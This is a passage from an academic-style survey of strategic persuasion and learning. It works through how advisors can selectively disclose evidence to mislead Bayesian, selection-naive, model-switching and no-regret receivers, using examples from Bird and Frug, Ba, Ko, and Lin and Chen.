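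In the first month he can't avoid teaching her something. Two Green draws come up 36 percent of the time if Green is right and 16 percent if Blue is right. A mixed pair comes up 48 percent of the time in either case, so he can't learn from it which is right, and he can't respond to it differently in the two cases. Whatever he does with mixed pairs, a Green report is 20 percentage points more likely if Green is right than if Blue is.

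He therefore begins by showing one of the two draws at random each month and remembering the other. Once he has enough private draws, he shows the new draw that goes against what they suggest whenever the two new draws differ. The draws differ in 48 percent of months, so this cancels the 20-point difference only if his private draws favour Green at least 42 percentage points (0.20/0.48) more often when Green is right than when Blue is right.

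He needs the majority of the private draws to be right at least 41.67 percentage points more often than it is wrong. With five draws, the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time and wrong 31.7 percent, a difference of only 37 points. With seven, it is right 71.0 percent of the time, and the difference is 42.04 points. From the eighth month on, contrarian reports are Green 49.9 percent of the time if Green is right and 50.1 percent if Blue is right. He can make the two rates equal by occasionally choosing at random instead, and he can continue forever.

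By then the politician has seen seven ordinary draws. If she started with even odds and all seven agreed, the odds are now 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, so she is 94.5 percent sure. If she must be 95 percent sure to enact a reform, she will never enact one. In almost half of cases the draws split four to three, and she stays at 60 percent permanently.

That margin is narrow. Bird and Frug report that a more complicated strategy also works against a politician who needs to be only 92.5 percent sure. But if each draw is right 65 percent of the time, the simple strategy needs 11 months, and a lead of five draws for one reform already makes her more than 95 percent sure. He can still end her learning in that case, but he can no longer be certain that she won't act first.

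At an accuracy of 0.8 he never gets that far, and she learns which reform is right whatever he does. The condition is the same for an advisor who knows the state and one who has to learn it, except at exactly 0.707. There, only the advisor who knows the state can keep her from learning which reform is right, because the other would need to be completely certain and never is. The condition doesn't depend on the politician's prior or on anything she knows privately, though she would keep learning from any source he doesn't control.

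### When the receiver is certain to learn

Bird and Frug extend the argument to any finite number of states and any rule about which reports an advisor may make from which data. Each state has a set of report frequencies that the advisor could produce in it. Their *manipulation-proof law of large numbers* holds that if no two of these sets overlap, the receiver's belief converges to the truth whatever the advisor does, even if he knows the state and changes his behaviour every month. In any month the chances of each report lie in the set for the true state, and so does the average of those chances over many months. The observed frequencies therefore end up close to that set and a fixed distance away from all the others, so the advisor can only delay the receiver's learning.

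If the sets overlap in more than a single point, she has very little protection. The advisor can induce any finite list of long-run beliefs that averages to her prior by giving each belief its own report frequency within the overlap. Suppose she starts at 0.3 and he wants her to end at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and at 0 in the rest. A good advisor always reports 50 percent passes. A bad one chooses at random once, at the start, and reports 50 percent passes with probability 3/7 and 40 percent otherwise. Other frequencies would leave her at 0.9 a quarter of the time and at 0.1 the rest.

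This result shows what an advisor could do, but he may not want to do it. A bad advisor who drew 40 percent would rather switch to 50, so he would have to be bound to the outcome of the lottery. The waiting phases in the acceptance example exist to solve that problem.

Advisors can mislead even when the receiver can always tell some states apart. Suppose an advisor is poor, average or excellent, with true pass rates of 20, 50 and 80 percent. Poor advisors can show pass rates from 4 to 36 percent, average ones from 25 to 75, and excellent ones from 64 to 96. Nobody could mistake a poor advisor for an excellent one, but an average advisor can imitate either. If 90 percent of advisors are average and the rest are split evenly between poor and excellent, each average advisor can toss a coin to choose which extreme to imitate forever. Whichever pass rate the receiver then sees, she thinks there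 is a 90 percent chance that the advisor is average, so she never becomes sure that he is poor or excellent.

The form of the reports matters too. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, the advisor takes three measurements, each of them −2, 0 or 2, discards one as unrepresentative and reports the average of the other two. Suppose each measurement is 2 with probability 4/9 and −2 with probability 2/9 in the positive state, and the reverse in the negative state. By choosing at random what to discard, with the right probabilities, he can give the reports the same distribution in both states. If the probabilities of 2 and −2 are instead about 0.47 and 0.19, he can still bring the average report to zero in both states, but the distributions differ. A receiver who counts how often each number appears then learns the truth, while one who keeps only a running average learns nothing.

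The law can also be used to calculate how much honest evidence would protect her. Suppose that in some months the examiner picks at random which grade the receiver sees. If she knows which months those are, any fixed share of them is enough, because she can ignore the rest. At an accuracy of 0.6, she needs about 37 such grades before the odds typically shift by a factor of 20, which would take about thirty years if the examiner picked at random in one month out of ten. If she can't tell which months are random, they must make up more than 58 percent of all months before the two sets separate.

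### A receiver who takes the reports at face value

Suppose the receiver knows everything except that the advisor chooses which grade to show. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) calls such a receiver selection-naive. She treats each report as a random draw, so at an accuracy of 0.6 she expects a good advisor to report a pass 60 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time.

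When reports have an accuracy of 0.6, a learner expects 60 percent passes from a good advisor and 40 percent from a bad one. A bad advisor who sanitises his reports shows her 64 percent, which fits a good advisor far better (a divergence of 0.003, against 0.117 for a bad one). The evidence in his favour typically reaches 20 to 1 after about 26 reports, and she ends up certain that he is good. At an accuracy of 0.8, she expects 80 percent from a good advisor and 20 percent from a bad one, and he can show at most 36 percent. That fits a bad advisor better, so she learns the truth even though her model is wrong.

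| Accuracy | Most passes a bad advisor can show | Passes she expects from a good one | Naive receiver concludes | Receiver who allows for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64% | 60% | he is good | may never learn |
| 0.65 | 58% | 65% | he is good | may never learn |
| 0.7 | 51% | 70% | he is good | may never learn |
| 0.8 | 36% | 80% | he is bad | learns that he is bad |

The threshold is 0.707 for both receivers. The naive receiver goes wrong when a bad advisor can show more than 50 percent passes, because 50 percent is halfway between the pass rates she expects from the two kinds of advisor. The other receiver can be prevented from telling the two kinds apart when the ranges of pass rates they can show overlap. These ranges mirror each other around 50 percent, so they overlap exactly when the bad advisor can reach 50 percent.

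The thresholds differ without this symmetry. If good advisors pass 90 percent of the time and bad ones 50 percent, a bad advisor can show at most 75 percent passes and a good one at least 81 percent, so a receiver who allows for selection always learns which type she faces. The naive receiver's break-even point is about 73 percent, so a bad advisor can still convince her that he is good.

The reports also won't always show her that something is wrong. At an accuracy of 0.6, a bad advisor can aim for 60 percent passes by showing the pass in 11 out of every 12 months when he has a choice. His reports then look exactly like a good advisor's unselected grades, and no test of them could tell the two apart. He can do this up to an accuracy of about 0.618. Above that, she still becomes certain that he is good, but she sees fewer passes than she expects from a good advisor. At 0.7 she sees 51 percent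 passes where she expected 70, a gap of four standard errors after a hundred reports. If she only does Bayesian updating, she won't take the gap as a sign that her model is wrong. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth still expects to converge on it, and gives zero probability to data that would lead her elsewhere.

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) finds a similar threshold for a learner who assumes that an expert's data all come from the best action. If the expert takes other actions often enough, the learner becomes "confidently wrong", and her losses grow in proportion to the number of decisions she makes. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) reports evidence on how common such naivety is. In an experiment by Enke, most people either ignored selection completely or allowed for it completely,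 with few in between.

### What the averaging rule protects

The beliefs of a receiver who allows for selection must average to her prior, while the naive receiver only thinks that hers will. This rule also limits how often the first receiver can be wrong in each state. According to *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023), the chance that she ends at a given belief in the bad state is the overall chance of that belief, multiplied by the probability it gives to the bad state and divided by the prior probability of that state. A belief that rules out the bad state gives it a probability of zero, so she never becomes certain that a bad advisor is good. If she starts with a 0.3 probability that an advisor is good, at most 2.3 percent of bad advisors can leave her 95 percent sure that they are good, whatever the reporting rules, whereas every bad advisor can do this to the naive receiver.

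Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray...on Average*, express this protection using the logarithm of the probability that a correct Bayesian gives to the true state. Whichever state is true, the expected value of this logarithm never falls below its starting value. An advisor can limit what she learns, but by this measure he can't expect to move her away from the truth.

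A wrong model removes the rule. When there are only two possible signals, here pass and fail, the gap between her average belief and her prior is

$$\big(\text{true rate of passes} - \text{rate she expects}\big)\times\big(\text{belief after a pass} - \text{belief after a fail}\big).$$

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for receivers who only partly trust the source of their signals. With a prior of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.6, the naive receiver expects 46 percent of reports to be passes, but 70 percent are, because good and bad advisors both sanitise. Her belief that the advisor is good is 0.39 after a pass and 0.22 after a fail, so a single report raises her average belief from 0.30 to 0.34. With more reports, the average rises to 1 and she accepts every advisor, whereas a receiver who allows for selection accepts at most 60 percent.

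A different wrong model makes her even easier to exploit. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who knows how accurate each source is but thinks the sources are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and she consults ten sources, each right 60 percent of the time. If the claim is true, the advisor arranges for exactly four of the ten to support it two-thirds of the time, and for all ten to support it the rest of the time. If it is false, he arranges the same pattern of opposition. Each source is still right 60 percent of the time, but when she sees four supporters out of ten, she takes that as evidence against the claim and gives it a probability of 31 percent.

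She therefore leans the wrong way two-thirds of the time, whichever state is true. With a single source, he could have brought her belief in a true claim to one-third or less only a third of the time. As the number of sources grows, he can lead her to whatever belief he chooses for each state, with a probability approaching one. If she had understood the arrangement, she could have worked out the truth every time from the number of supporters. Levy and colleagues call this a worst case because their advisor can commit to the whole arrangement and their receiver notices no correlation at all.

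Molavi (2025) shows in *Misspecified Bayesianism* how general the loss is. Beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule under some model, right or wrong, if the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. The naive receiver passes this test because a prior of 0.3 is a mixture of certainty that the advisor is good, with weight 0.3, and certainty that he is bad, with weight 0.7. If there are finitely many states and the receiver gives each a positive probability, the test rules out essentially nothing. The only limit on the advisor is then the evidence he has to show, which is why even the naive receiver learns the truth when the grades are right four times in five.

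## The view that doubt disciplines the advisor

A receiver who takes an advisor's graded reports at face value could still protect herself by asking whether another explanation fits them better. If grades are 70 percent accurate, for instance, a bad advisor's reports contain considerably fewer passes than she expects from a good one. If she also considers that he may be bad and always show the better of two grades, that explanation would typically be 20 times as likely as hers after about 38 reports. An advisor may have to behave better if receivers make such comparisons and act on them than if they only update their beliefs within one model.

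### Comparing a model with a rival

The usual rule comes from Ba. The receiver uses one model at a time and keeps a rival in reserve. In each period she works out the Bayes factor,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sum_{\omega'} \pi'(\omega') \prod_{\tau<t} q'(y_\tau \mid a_\tau,\omega')}{\sum_{\omega} \pi(\omega)\prod_{\tau<t} q(y_\tau \mid a_\tau,\omega)}.$$

Each product is the probability of all the results y she has seen, given the actions a she took. ω stands for whatever her model leaves unknown, such as a success rate, and π(ω) is the weight her prior gives to each possibility. The primes mark the rival's versions. She switches to the rival if the factor rises above a threshold α > 1, and switches back if it falls below 1/α. The statisticians Kass and Raftery recommend a threshold of 20 for strong evidence.

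Between switches she is an ordinary Bayesian. Instead of using one model at a time, she could give each a probability and average their predictions, but Ba doubts that people can do this with views as different as earth-centred and sun-centred astronomy. The learner also doesn't run experiments to find out which model is better. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, compares her to a flat-earth believer who never tests the belief but might change his mind after talking to an old friend.

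The rule can correct the receiver who was certain that a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. If her rival model is that the coin is fair, the factor typically passes 20 after about 150 tosses. If her rival model is that the coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, she will almost certainly keep her original model, because the rival fits even worse. Ba contrasts this rule with others that test a model by itself. In work by Cho and Kasa, people compare their predictions with results, and in Ortoleva's, they reconsider when something happens that they thought very unlikely. Under either rule, the receiver would notice that something was wrong, but she would still need a better explanation to switch to.

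### When following the advice hides the state

Ko applies the Bayes factor rule to a sender who permanently commits to an announced information structure and faces a new receiver each period. Receivers see all past signals, actions and payoffs. Under their rival model, the sender's signals are uninformative. Each signal is as frequent overall as under the announced structure, but equally likely in both states.

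Whether the history distinguishes the two models depends on which actions receivers take. An action is *revealing* if its payoff differs between states, so anyone who sees the payoff can work out the state. If the payoff is the same in both states, the action is *non-revealing*.

In Ko's first example, a traffic authority wants drivers to keep to the speed limit. Police are out on 30 percent of days. Speeding, the revealing action, gains a driver 1 if there are no police and loses 1 if there are, while keeping to the limit gets 0 either way. The authority puts up a warning sign on every day with police and on three-sevenths of the days without. The numbers are the same as the prosecutor's in the courtroom example. The sign is up on 60 percent of days, police are out on half of those, and drivers slow down whenever they see the sign.

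| What drivers observe | Probability if the announced scheme is true | Probability if signs mean nothing | Effect on the Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (they slow down) | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| No sign, no police | 0.40 | 0.28 | × 0.7 |
| No sign, police | 0 | 0.12 | never happens |

The factor can only fall, so drivers never switch. After ten days without a sign, the announced scheme is about 35 times as likely as its rival. Drivers find out whether police were there only on days without a sign, when the authority is completely truthful. The sign is wrong half the time, but drivers slow down when they see it, so they never learn when it was wrong.

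Ko proves that, in general, if the sender always prefers a non-revealing action, his best scheme for a single encounter is also his best scheme in the long run, however patient he is. The result covers every rival model that predicts the same frequency of signals.

Testing against a rival of that kind wouldn't expose a dishonest authority either. Ko's authority has to keep its promise, but suppose it could secretly put up the sign every day. Drivers would slow down every day and learn nothing about the police. Both models predict a sign on 60 percent of days, so the factor would stay at 1 even after a hundred signs in a row. If a driver's rival model were instead "the sign is always up," each sign would multiply the factor by 1/0.6, and the factor would pass 20 on the sixth day.

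### When following the advice reveals the state

Ko's second example has the same numbers, but the seller wants buyers to take the revealing action. Thirty percent of products are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one, or gets 0 if she doesn't buy. The seller earns 1 per sale. He labels all the good products and three-sevenths of the bad ones "high", and the rest "low". Buyers buy whenever they see "high".

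| What buyers observe | Probability if the announced scheme is true | Probability if labels mean nothing | Effect on the Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High", and the product is good | 0.30 | 0.18 | × 0.6 |
| "High", and the product is bad | 0.30 | 0.42 | × 1.4 |
| "Low" (they don't buy) | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |

If the threshold is below 1.4, buyers switch as soon as their first purchase turns out bad, which happens half the time. A good first purchase counts in the seller's favor, but three bad ones straight after it raise the factor to 1.65, which is above the threshold, so buyers switch then too. The seller therefore keeps their trust with a probability of less than one half. Ko simulated 100,000 histories with a threshold of 1.39, and this probability settled at about 0.32.

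The seller averages 0.6 sales a month while buyers trust him, but because he risks losing their trust, his long-run average is only 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.19. If he labelled every product truthfully, he would sell 0.3 a month and never lose their trust, because every purchase would be good and would multiply the factor by 0.3. A patient seller therefore prefers full disclosure, but an impatient one may not, since the persuasive scheme sells more on average in each of the first five months.

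At such a low threshold, no other scheme does better in the long run. Buyers buy only when they are at least 50 percent sure, and with that much confidence a bad purchase always raises the factor by at least 1.4, so the seller loses them unless their first purchase is good. If he sells in a share s of months, the first purchase is good with a probability of at most 0.3/s, so his long-run sales can't exceed s × 0.3/s, or 0.3.

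At slightly higher thresholds, the seller does best with a scheme between the persuasive one and full disclosure. In one scheme that Ko simulates, he also puts a special seal on some of the good products and never on a bad one. If he seals half of the good products and halves the share of bad products he labels "high", he sells 0.45 a month while buyers trust him, and a third of those products are bad. Each sealed product multiplies the factor by 0.3, which makes buyers less likely to stop trusting him after later disappointments. With a threshold of 1.6, they keep trusting him with a probability of about 0.86, so he sells about 0.39 a month in the long run. He would sell about 0.28 under the persuasive scheme and 0.30 under full disclosure.

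### Distrust that never ends

Buyers who switch away from the seller never return. If they think labels mean nothing, they give every product a 30 percent chance of being good and don't buy. From then on they see only labels. Both models predict "high" 60 percent of the time, so the labels don't change the factor, even though the seller has kept his word throughout.

The buyers lose nothing from this under the persuasive scheme, because half of what they bought was bad and they gained nothing on average. But it can happen with a seller who is worth listening to. Suppose he puts the label "high" on all the good products and only one-seventh of the bad ones. Three in four products labelled "high" are then good, and buyers gain 0.2 a month by following the labels. A bad purchase is now more surprising, so it multiplies the factor by 2.8. If their threshold is 2 and their first purchase is bad,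 which happens a quarter of the time, they lose that 0.2 a month forever.

A few trial purchases would typically bring buyers back to the announced scheme. They return when the factor falls below one half, and each purchase of a product labelled "high" changes its logarithm by −0.43 on average, so about four would be enough to bring it down from 2.8. Buyers who choose only the best action under their current model never make these purchases, because they expect to lose 0.4 on each, though they would in fact gain 0.5. Ko suggests studying a forward-looking receiver who experiments, but leaves this to future work.

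They would also recover if they could see how the products they didn't buy turned out. Under the persuasive scheme, a product labelled "low" is always bad, and each one they saw would multiply the factor by 0.7. They would typically trust the seller again within three or four months. Ko proves that if every action is revealing, receivers end up believing the announced scheme with probability one. The persuasive scheme is then at least as good as any other for a patient enough sender.

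A different rival belief would have a similar effect. If they had switched to believing that labels mean nothing and that 80 percent of products get "high", they would still see "high" only 60 percent of the time, and after about 29 months this would typically make the announced scheme 20 times as likely as the rival.

### Wrong models that survive testing

Ko's receivers start with the true model, so doubt can only lead them away from it. Ba asks whether doubt can lead a receiver who starts with a false model to abandon it. In Ba's sense, a model *persists* against a rival if there is a positive probability that the receiver eventually settles on it for good. Ko's definition is stronger, requiring that she never abandon the model.

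Ba's example is an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales are the sum of his effort and talent, multiplied by the demand for art. These efforts cost 0, 1.5 and 5. His talent is really 1 and demand is 2, so his best effort is 1, which leaves him 2.5.

If he is sure that his talent is 2, he infers from sales of 4 at an effort of 1 that demand is only 1.33. He expects another unit of effort to bring in less than the 1.5 it costs, so he stops making an effort. He now sells 2, which fits a talent of 2 and a demand of 1 exactly. The true model also predicts 2, so the Bayes factor stops changing. If it hasn't passed the threshold by then, he keeps his mistaken belief and loses 0.5 in every period.

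If he is sure that his talent is 0, he can't settle. At an effort of 1 he infers a demand of 4, which makes an effort of 2 worthwhile. At 2 he infers a demand of 3, which makes 1 the better choice. No single level of demand explains both results, so the true model fits better and he eventually adopts it, however high his threshold. Ba concludes that overconfidence is more likely to last than underconfidence. This conclusion depends partly on allowing only three levels of effort. In the earlier example, where a worker could choose any effort, one who underrated herself also settled at a point where her beliefs fitted her results exactly.

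Ba's general result is that a false model can persist against every rival, including the truth, if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that someone using only that model could settle into and the receiver starts with suitable beliefs. If the model has no such equilibrium, no switching threshold can make it persist against every rival, because a rival that differs slightly in the direction of the truth will fit better. The receiver who was sure of a 60 percent coin would switch even to a 59 percent coin, typically after about 760 tosses.

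Testing can help some receivers but not others. The buyer of projects who overlooks the link between managers and markets would soon discover the mistake by testing that model against one that includes the link. Testing doesn't help the receiver who always follows advice because she underrates her own judgement, since her model correctly predicts everything she sees.

Testing also limits how much an advisor can mislead a receiver who takes his selected grades at face value. If she tests her model against the right rival, a bad advisor must match the passes she expects from a good one. This lowers the highest accuracy at which he can make her certain that he is good from 0.707 to about 0.618. Between these figures, testing would teach her to allow for his selection. At an accuracy of 0.6, he hardly needs to be careful, because even if he always shows the better grade, she would typically need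 about 890 monthly reports, or 74 years, to detect the difference.

In the earlier version of Ba's paper, which applies the theory to investors, extreme pessimism about the stock market is more likely to persist than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out and see nothing that contradicts them, while optimists trade and gradually learn. An advisor who frightens people away from something is therefore less likely to be proved wrong by their experience than one who talks them into it. This matches Ko's two examples, in which the traffic authority wants people to hold back and the seller wants them to act.

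A receiver might instead fear that her model leaves something out, without having a particular rival model in mind. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies someone who hedges against this possibility. Her concern fades when a model explains her past observations well and grows when it doesn't, so her behaviour can cycle. An advisor who gives her exactly the results she expects would calm this kind of doubt too.

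### Which rivals she considers

Even if she considers the true model, she may not adopt it or keep it. As the example of the selectively reported treatment showed, the Bayes factor penalizes a model for any probability it assigned to possibilities that turned out to be wrong.

Under some technical conditions, Ba proves that a model can withstand every rival only if its prior gives a weight of at least 1/α to the explanations that support a suitable self-confirming equilibrium. If the threshold α is 20, that weight is 5 percent. A true model that spreads its prior evenly over fifty explanations gives the right one only 2 percent, so she could leave it for a simple false model that predicts the same results. Ba uses this to explain why a crude two-sided view of politics can replace a more complicated correct one among people who don't fully allow for media bias.

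The prior also affects whether she reaches the equilibrium that would sustain a false model. In another of Ba's examples, a person chooses between two tasks that each succeed half the time. She thinks the first succeeds 50 percent of the time if she is lucky and 30 percent if she isn't, and the second 40 percent of the time either way. The rival model is true, and her threshold for switching to it is 1.1. If she were sure she was lucky, she would choose the first task forever and see exactly what she expected. But she starts out undecided. If her first attempt succeeds, the factor becomes 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which is above her threshold, so she switches to the rival. If it fails, she decides she is unlucky and takes the second task. That task succeeds more often than she expects, and she eventually gives up her model. An advisor who wanted her to keep believing in her luck would have to convince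 her of it almost completely at the start.

She can also consider too many rivals. Suppose a fair coin is tossed five times, and she has 32 rival models, one for each possible sequence, each 99 percent sure of every toss. One of them will get all five right. The observed tosses are about 30 times as likely under that model as under the fair-coin model, so she abandons the true model. Ba shows that with no limit on the number of rivals, even the true model may fail to persist, and that the main results still hold if the threshold is high enough relative to that number. An advisor who makes up stories after seeing the data can exploit a receiver who is willing to consider all of them.

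A false model can last even though it fits badly if the person using it compares it only with models of the same kind. A monopolist who believes that demand falls in a straight line as price rises, and who considers only other straight lines, may keep the best of them forever.

She may also fail to look at the evidence that would decide between her model and the correct rival. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein study people who consider a correct alternative but, as Ba describes it, attend only to data that matter for their decisions under their current model. The investor with the commission-hungry adviser sees no reason to study funds he never named, even if their records are free, because she thinks she already knows what the records contain. If she followed ten such funds whose results were independent of each other, a rival model with their true success rate would typically be 20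 times as likely as hers after 15 months.

People can also change their models by copying others who do better. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani study a population in which a few people adopt a broader model than everyone else, and a model spreads if it leads to actions that earn more. They find that a broader model can fit the data better and still fail to spread because it leads to worse actions. Someone with two errors that cancel out, for instance, may do worse after correcting only one. Fudenberg and Lanzani also find that no broader model can displace a self-confirming equilibrium. Suppose a few of the people who always follow advice start to think their own judgement might be good. If they keep following advice anyway, they earn the same as everyone else, so nobody has a reason to copy them.

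### How strong the evidence must be

A high threshold protects an honest advisor. Under the seller's persuasive scheme, the factor stays the same on average from one month to the next, since 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. It therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. In the same way, buyers with a threshold of α abandon the seller with probability at most 1/α.

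| Threshold | Probability that buyers keep trusting the persuasive scheme | Seller's long-run sales per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 1.6 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 2 | at least 0.50 | at least 0.30 |
| 20 | at least 0.95 | at least 0.57 |

Full disclosure sells 0.30. In Ko's simulations, the two schemes are equally good at a threshold between 1.6 and 1.7, far below the 20 that Kass and Raftery recommend. At a threshold of 20, the seller can do nearly as well as if buyers had no doubts.

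A high threshold doesn't protect a liar in the same way. Suppose the seller announces the persuasive scheme but labels every product "high". Buyers then buy every month, and 70 percent of their purchases are bad. The logarithm of the factor rises by 0.08 per purchase on average, so the factor typically takes about 36 purchases to reach a threshold of 20, and it eventually reaches any threshold. Buyers lose 0.4 per purchase on average, or about 15 in total, before they stop. With a threshold of 1.39, they would stop after the first purchase 70 percent of the time.

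The threshold also affects how the seller treats buyers when he keeps his word. If it is below 1.4, a patient seller discloses everything and buyers gain 0.3 a month. If it is 20, he can average at least 0.57 sales a month, and since at most 0.3 sales a month can be good, buyers gain at most 0.03. Buyers who switch on weak evidence are poor statisticians, but the seller treats them better. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) finds something similar in games, where each side's payoff depends on what the other does. The paper evaluates models by what the people who hold them actually earn, and Ba notes that in such settings a wrong model can lead to mistakes that benefit the person who makes them.

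Buyers gain from being so easily put off only if the seller knows this and can commit to a scheme that accounts for it. Otherwise, buyers with a threshold below 1.4 leave after a bad first purchase, even when three in four of the products he recommends are good.

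## How much an advisor can gain from a receiver who learns

Buyers who weigh the seller's announced scheme against a rival are still reasoning with models. Many people do something simpler. When they hear a message, they repeat what worked the last few times they heard it. Computer scientists have studied advisors who face such receivers and can put fairly exact limits on how much an advisor can gain from them.

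### Regret and swap regret

Their yardstick is *regret*. In period t the receiver hears a signal s<sub>t</sub>, takes an action a<sub>t</sub> and earns v(a<sub>t</sub>, ω<sub>t</sub>), where ω<sub>t</sub> is the state. After T periods her regret is

$$\max_{d}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[v\big(d(s_t),\omega_t\big)-v\big(a_t,\omega_t\big)\Big],$$

where d can be any fixed rule that names one action for each signal. It measures how much more the best such rule, picked with hindsight, would have earned on the same history. *Swap regret* replaces d(s<sub>t</sub>) with d(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), so the rule may also depend on what she actually did. It captures thoughts like "every time I heard 'high' and held back, I should have bought". A rule can ignore a<sub>t</sub>, so swap regret is never smaller than regret.

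A way of learning has *no regret* if the learner's average regret per period goes to zero whatever the advisor does, and *no swap regret* if her average swap regret does too. Neither definition involves beliefs. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, note that known learning rules achieve both, even when the receiver sees only the result of the action she took. Under these rules, total regret grows no faster than the square root of T, so a history a hundred times longer cuts the limit on average regret to a tenth. Rules that work with so little feedback must keep trying every action now and then, so the person who always follows advice and never tests her own judgement isn't using such a rule.

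### What the advisor can count on

In these models the advisor does not commit to an information structure in advance. Each period, the receiver decides how she will respond to each signal, and then the advisor chooses his information structure, which she never sees. If a prosecutor met a rational judge only once on these terms, he would say "guilty" about every defendant, and she would ignore him. A judge who learns from experience convicts on "guilty" only as long as doing so has turned out well for her, so the prosecutor's record takes the place of the commitment in the courtroom example.

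He does have to leave her a margin. At the benchmark, half the defendants he calls guilty are guilty, so convicting and acquitting are equally good for her and she might do either. If he calls a third of innocent defendants guilty instead of three-sevenths, 56 percent of those he calls guilty are guilty, which gives her a reason to convict. He then gets convictions in 53 percent of cases instead of 60. For receivers who go by past frequencies, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, proved that a fixed scheme with a small enough margin brings the advisor as close as he likes to the benchmark. In a later paper, Lin and Chen proved the same for every no-regret receiver. The advisor needs to know only an upper limit on her regret, not how she learns.

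A judge with average regret r may wrongly acquit in some of the cases the prosecutor labels "guilty", and this share can be larger when she gains less from convicting. A small margin therefore risks many acquittals, but widening it means the prosecutor gives up some convictions. With the best margin, he loses an amount proportional to the square root of r.

His possible gain above the benchmark is much smaller, and one can derive it directly in the courtroom example. Suppose that, out of all defendants, she convicts a share x who are innocent and a share y who are guilty. Acquitting everyone would have corrected the first group of verdicts and made the second group wrong, so her average regret is at least x − y. She convicts x + y = (x − y) + 2y in total, and y can't exceed 0.3, so the share she convicts is at most 0.6 plus her average regret.

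| Judge's average regret per case | Convictions the prosecutor can secure | Most convictions he can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.5% | 61% |
| 0.0001 | 58.5% | 60.01% |

If her total regret after T cases is √T, the first row describes her after ten thousand cases and the second after a hundred million. The left-hand figure assumes that she errs in the way that hurts him most. A real judge has no reason to do that, but Lin and Chen show that he could not remove the square root by changing his strategy.

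### A receiver who bets on the record

Chen and Lin also found a receiver whom the advisor can beat by a wide margin. In a version of their example, a broker takes the other side of his client's bets. Each month a price rises or falls with equal probability. The client bets on which it will do, earning 1 if she is right, while the broker earns 1 if she is wrong. He knows which way the price will go and sends her a red or a blue signal. She counts the past rises and falls for each colour, bets on whichever has been more common for the colour she sees, and tosses a coin if they are tied.

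If the client knew his scheme, the advisor could do no better than tell her nothing and win half the time, since any information would help her. But she learns from experience, so he sends blue until a month when the price will rise and sends red that month. Then he sends blue until a month when the price will fall, sends red again, and so on.

| Month | Price | Signal | Her tally for that signal (rises–falls) | Her bet | Broker's expected gain |
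|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls | blue | 0–0 | coin toss | 0.5 |
| 2 | rises | red | 0–0 | coin toss | 0.5 |
| 3 | rises | blue | 0–1 | fall | 1 |
| 4 | falls | red | 1–0 | rise | 1 |
| 5 | falls | blue | 1–1 | coin toss | 0.5 |
| 6 | falls | blue | 1–2 | fall | 0 |
| 7 | rises | red | 1–1 | coin toss | 0.5 |
| 8 | falls | red | 2–1 | rise | 1 |

The red months always alternate between rises and falls. Before each rise her red tally is level and she tosses a coin. Before each fall it shows one more rise, so she bets on a rise and loses. He therefore wins three-quarters of the red months. The price he is waiting for comes up half the time, so half of all months are red. In the blue months her tally eventually drifts well to one side, and she makes the same bet for long stretches while the price keeps changing, so he wins half. Overall he wins 5/8 of the time. (The prices in the table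 are chosen to give the same average.)

The advisor needs to know exactly how the receiver learns, but he doesn't need to observe her beliefs, because he can keep the same tally himself. He also needs to change his scheme from month to month. Chen and Lin remark that an advisor who uses a fixed scheme can't do much better than the benchmark. Jehiel and Samuelson's advisor won the game of checks in the same way.

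This client has large regret, however. She is right in a quarter of the red months, while always betting on a rise after red would have been right in half of them, so her regret grows by an eighth of a unit per month. A receiver with no regret would do about as well as someone who always bets on a rise. She would be right half the time, and the broker would get no more than half. Such a receiver would treat a tally of 2–1 as nearly level and bet at random, with odds slightly favoring the outcome that is ahead.

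### Exploiting a receiver who has no regret

In richer problems a receiver can have no regret and still lose a great deal to the advisor. In Lin and Chen's example she has three actions. Buying earns her 1 if the price rises and loses her 1 if it falls. Selling short earns her 0.1 if it falls and loses her 1 if it rises. Waiting earns her nothing. The advisor gains or loses only in months when she waits, gaining 2 if the price then rises and losing 2 if it falls. (Lin and Chen's payoff table also has him lose 2 when she buys before a fall, but their proof counts this as zero, and the gain below depends on that.) A receiver who understood him would wait only if a rise was no more likely than a fall, so he could never expect a profit, and the benchmark is zero.

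For each signal, the receiver adds up what each action would have earned her so far and takes the action with the highest total. In an example with 400 months, each half has equal numbers of rises and falls. In the first half the advisor tells the truth, sending red before falls and blue before rises. In the second half he swaps the colours.

| Months | Signal and price | What she does | Her total | Advisor's total |
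|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 red, price falls | sells short | +10 | 0 |
| First half | 100 blue, price rises | buys | +100 | 0 |
| Second half | first 10 red, price rises | sells short | −10 | 0 |
| Second half | other 90 red, price rises | waits | 0 | +180 |
| Second half | 100 blue, price falls | buys | −100 | 0 |

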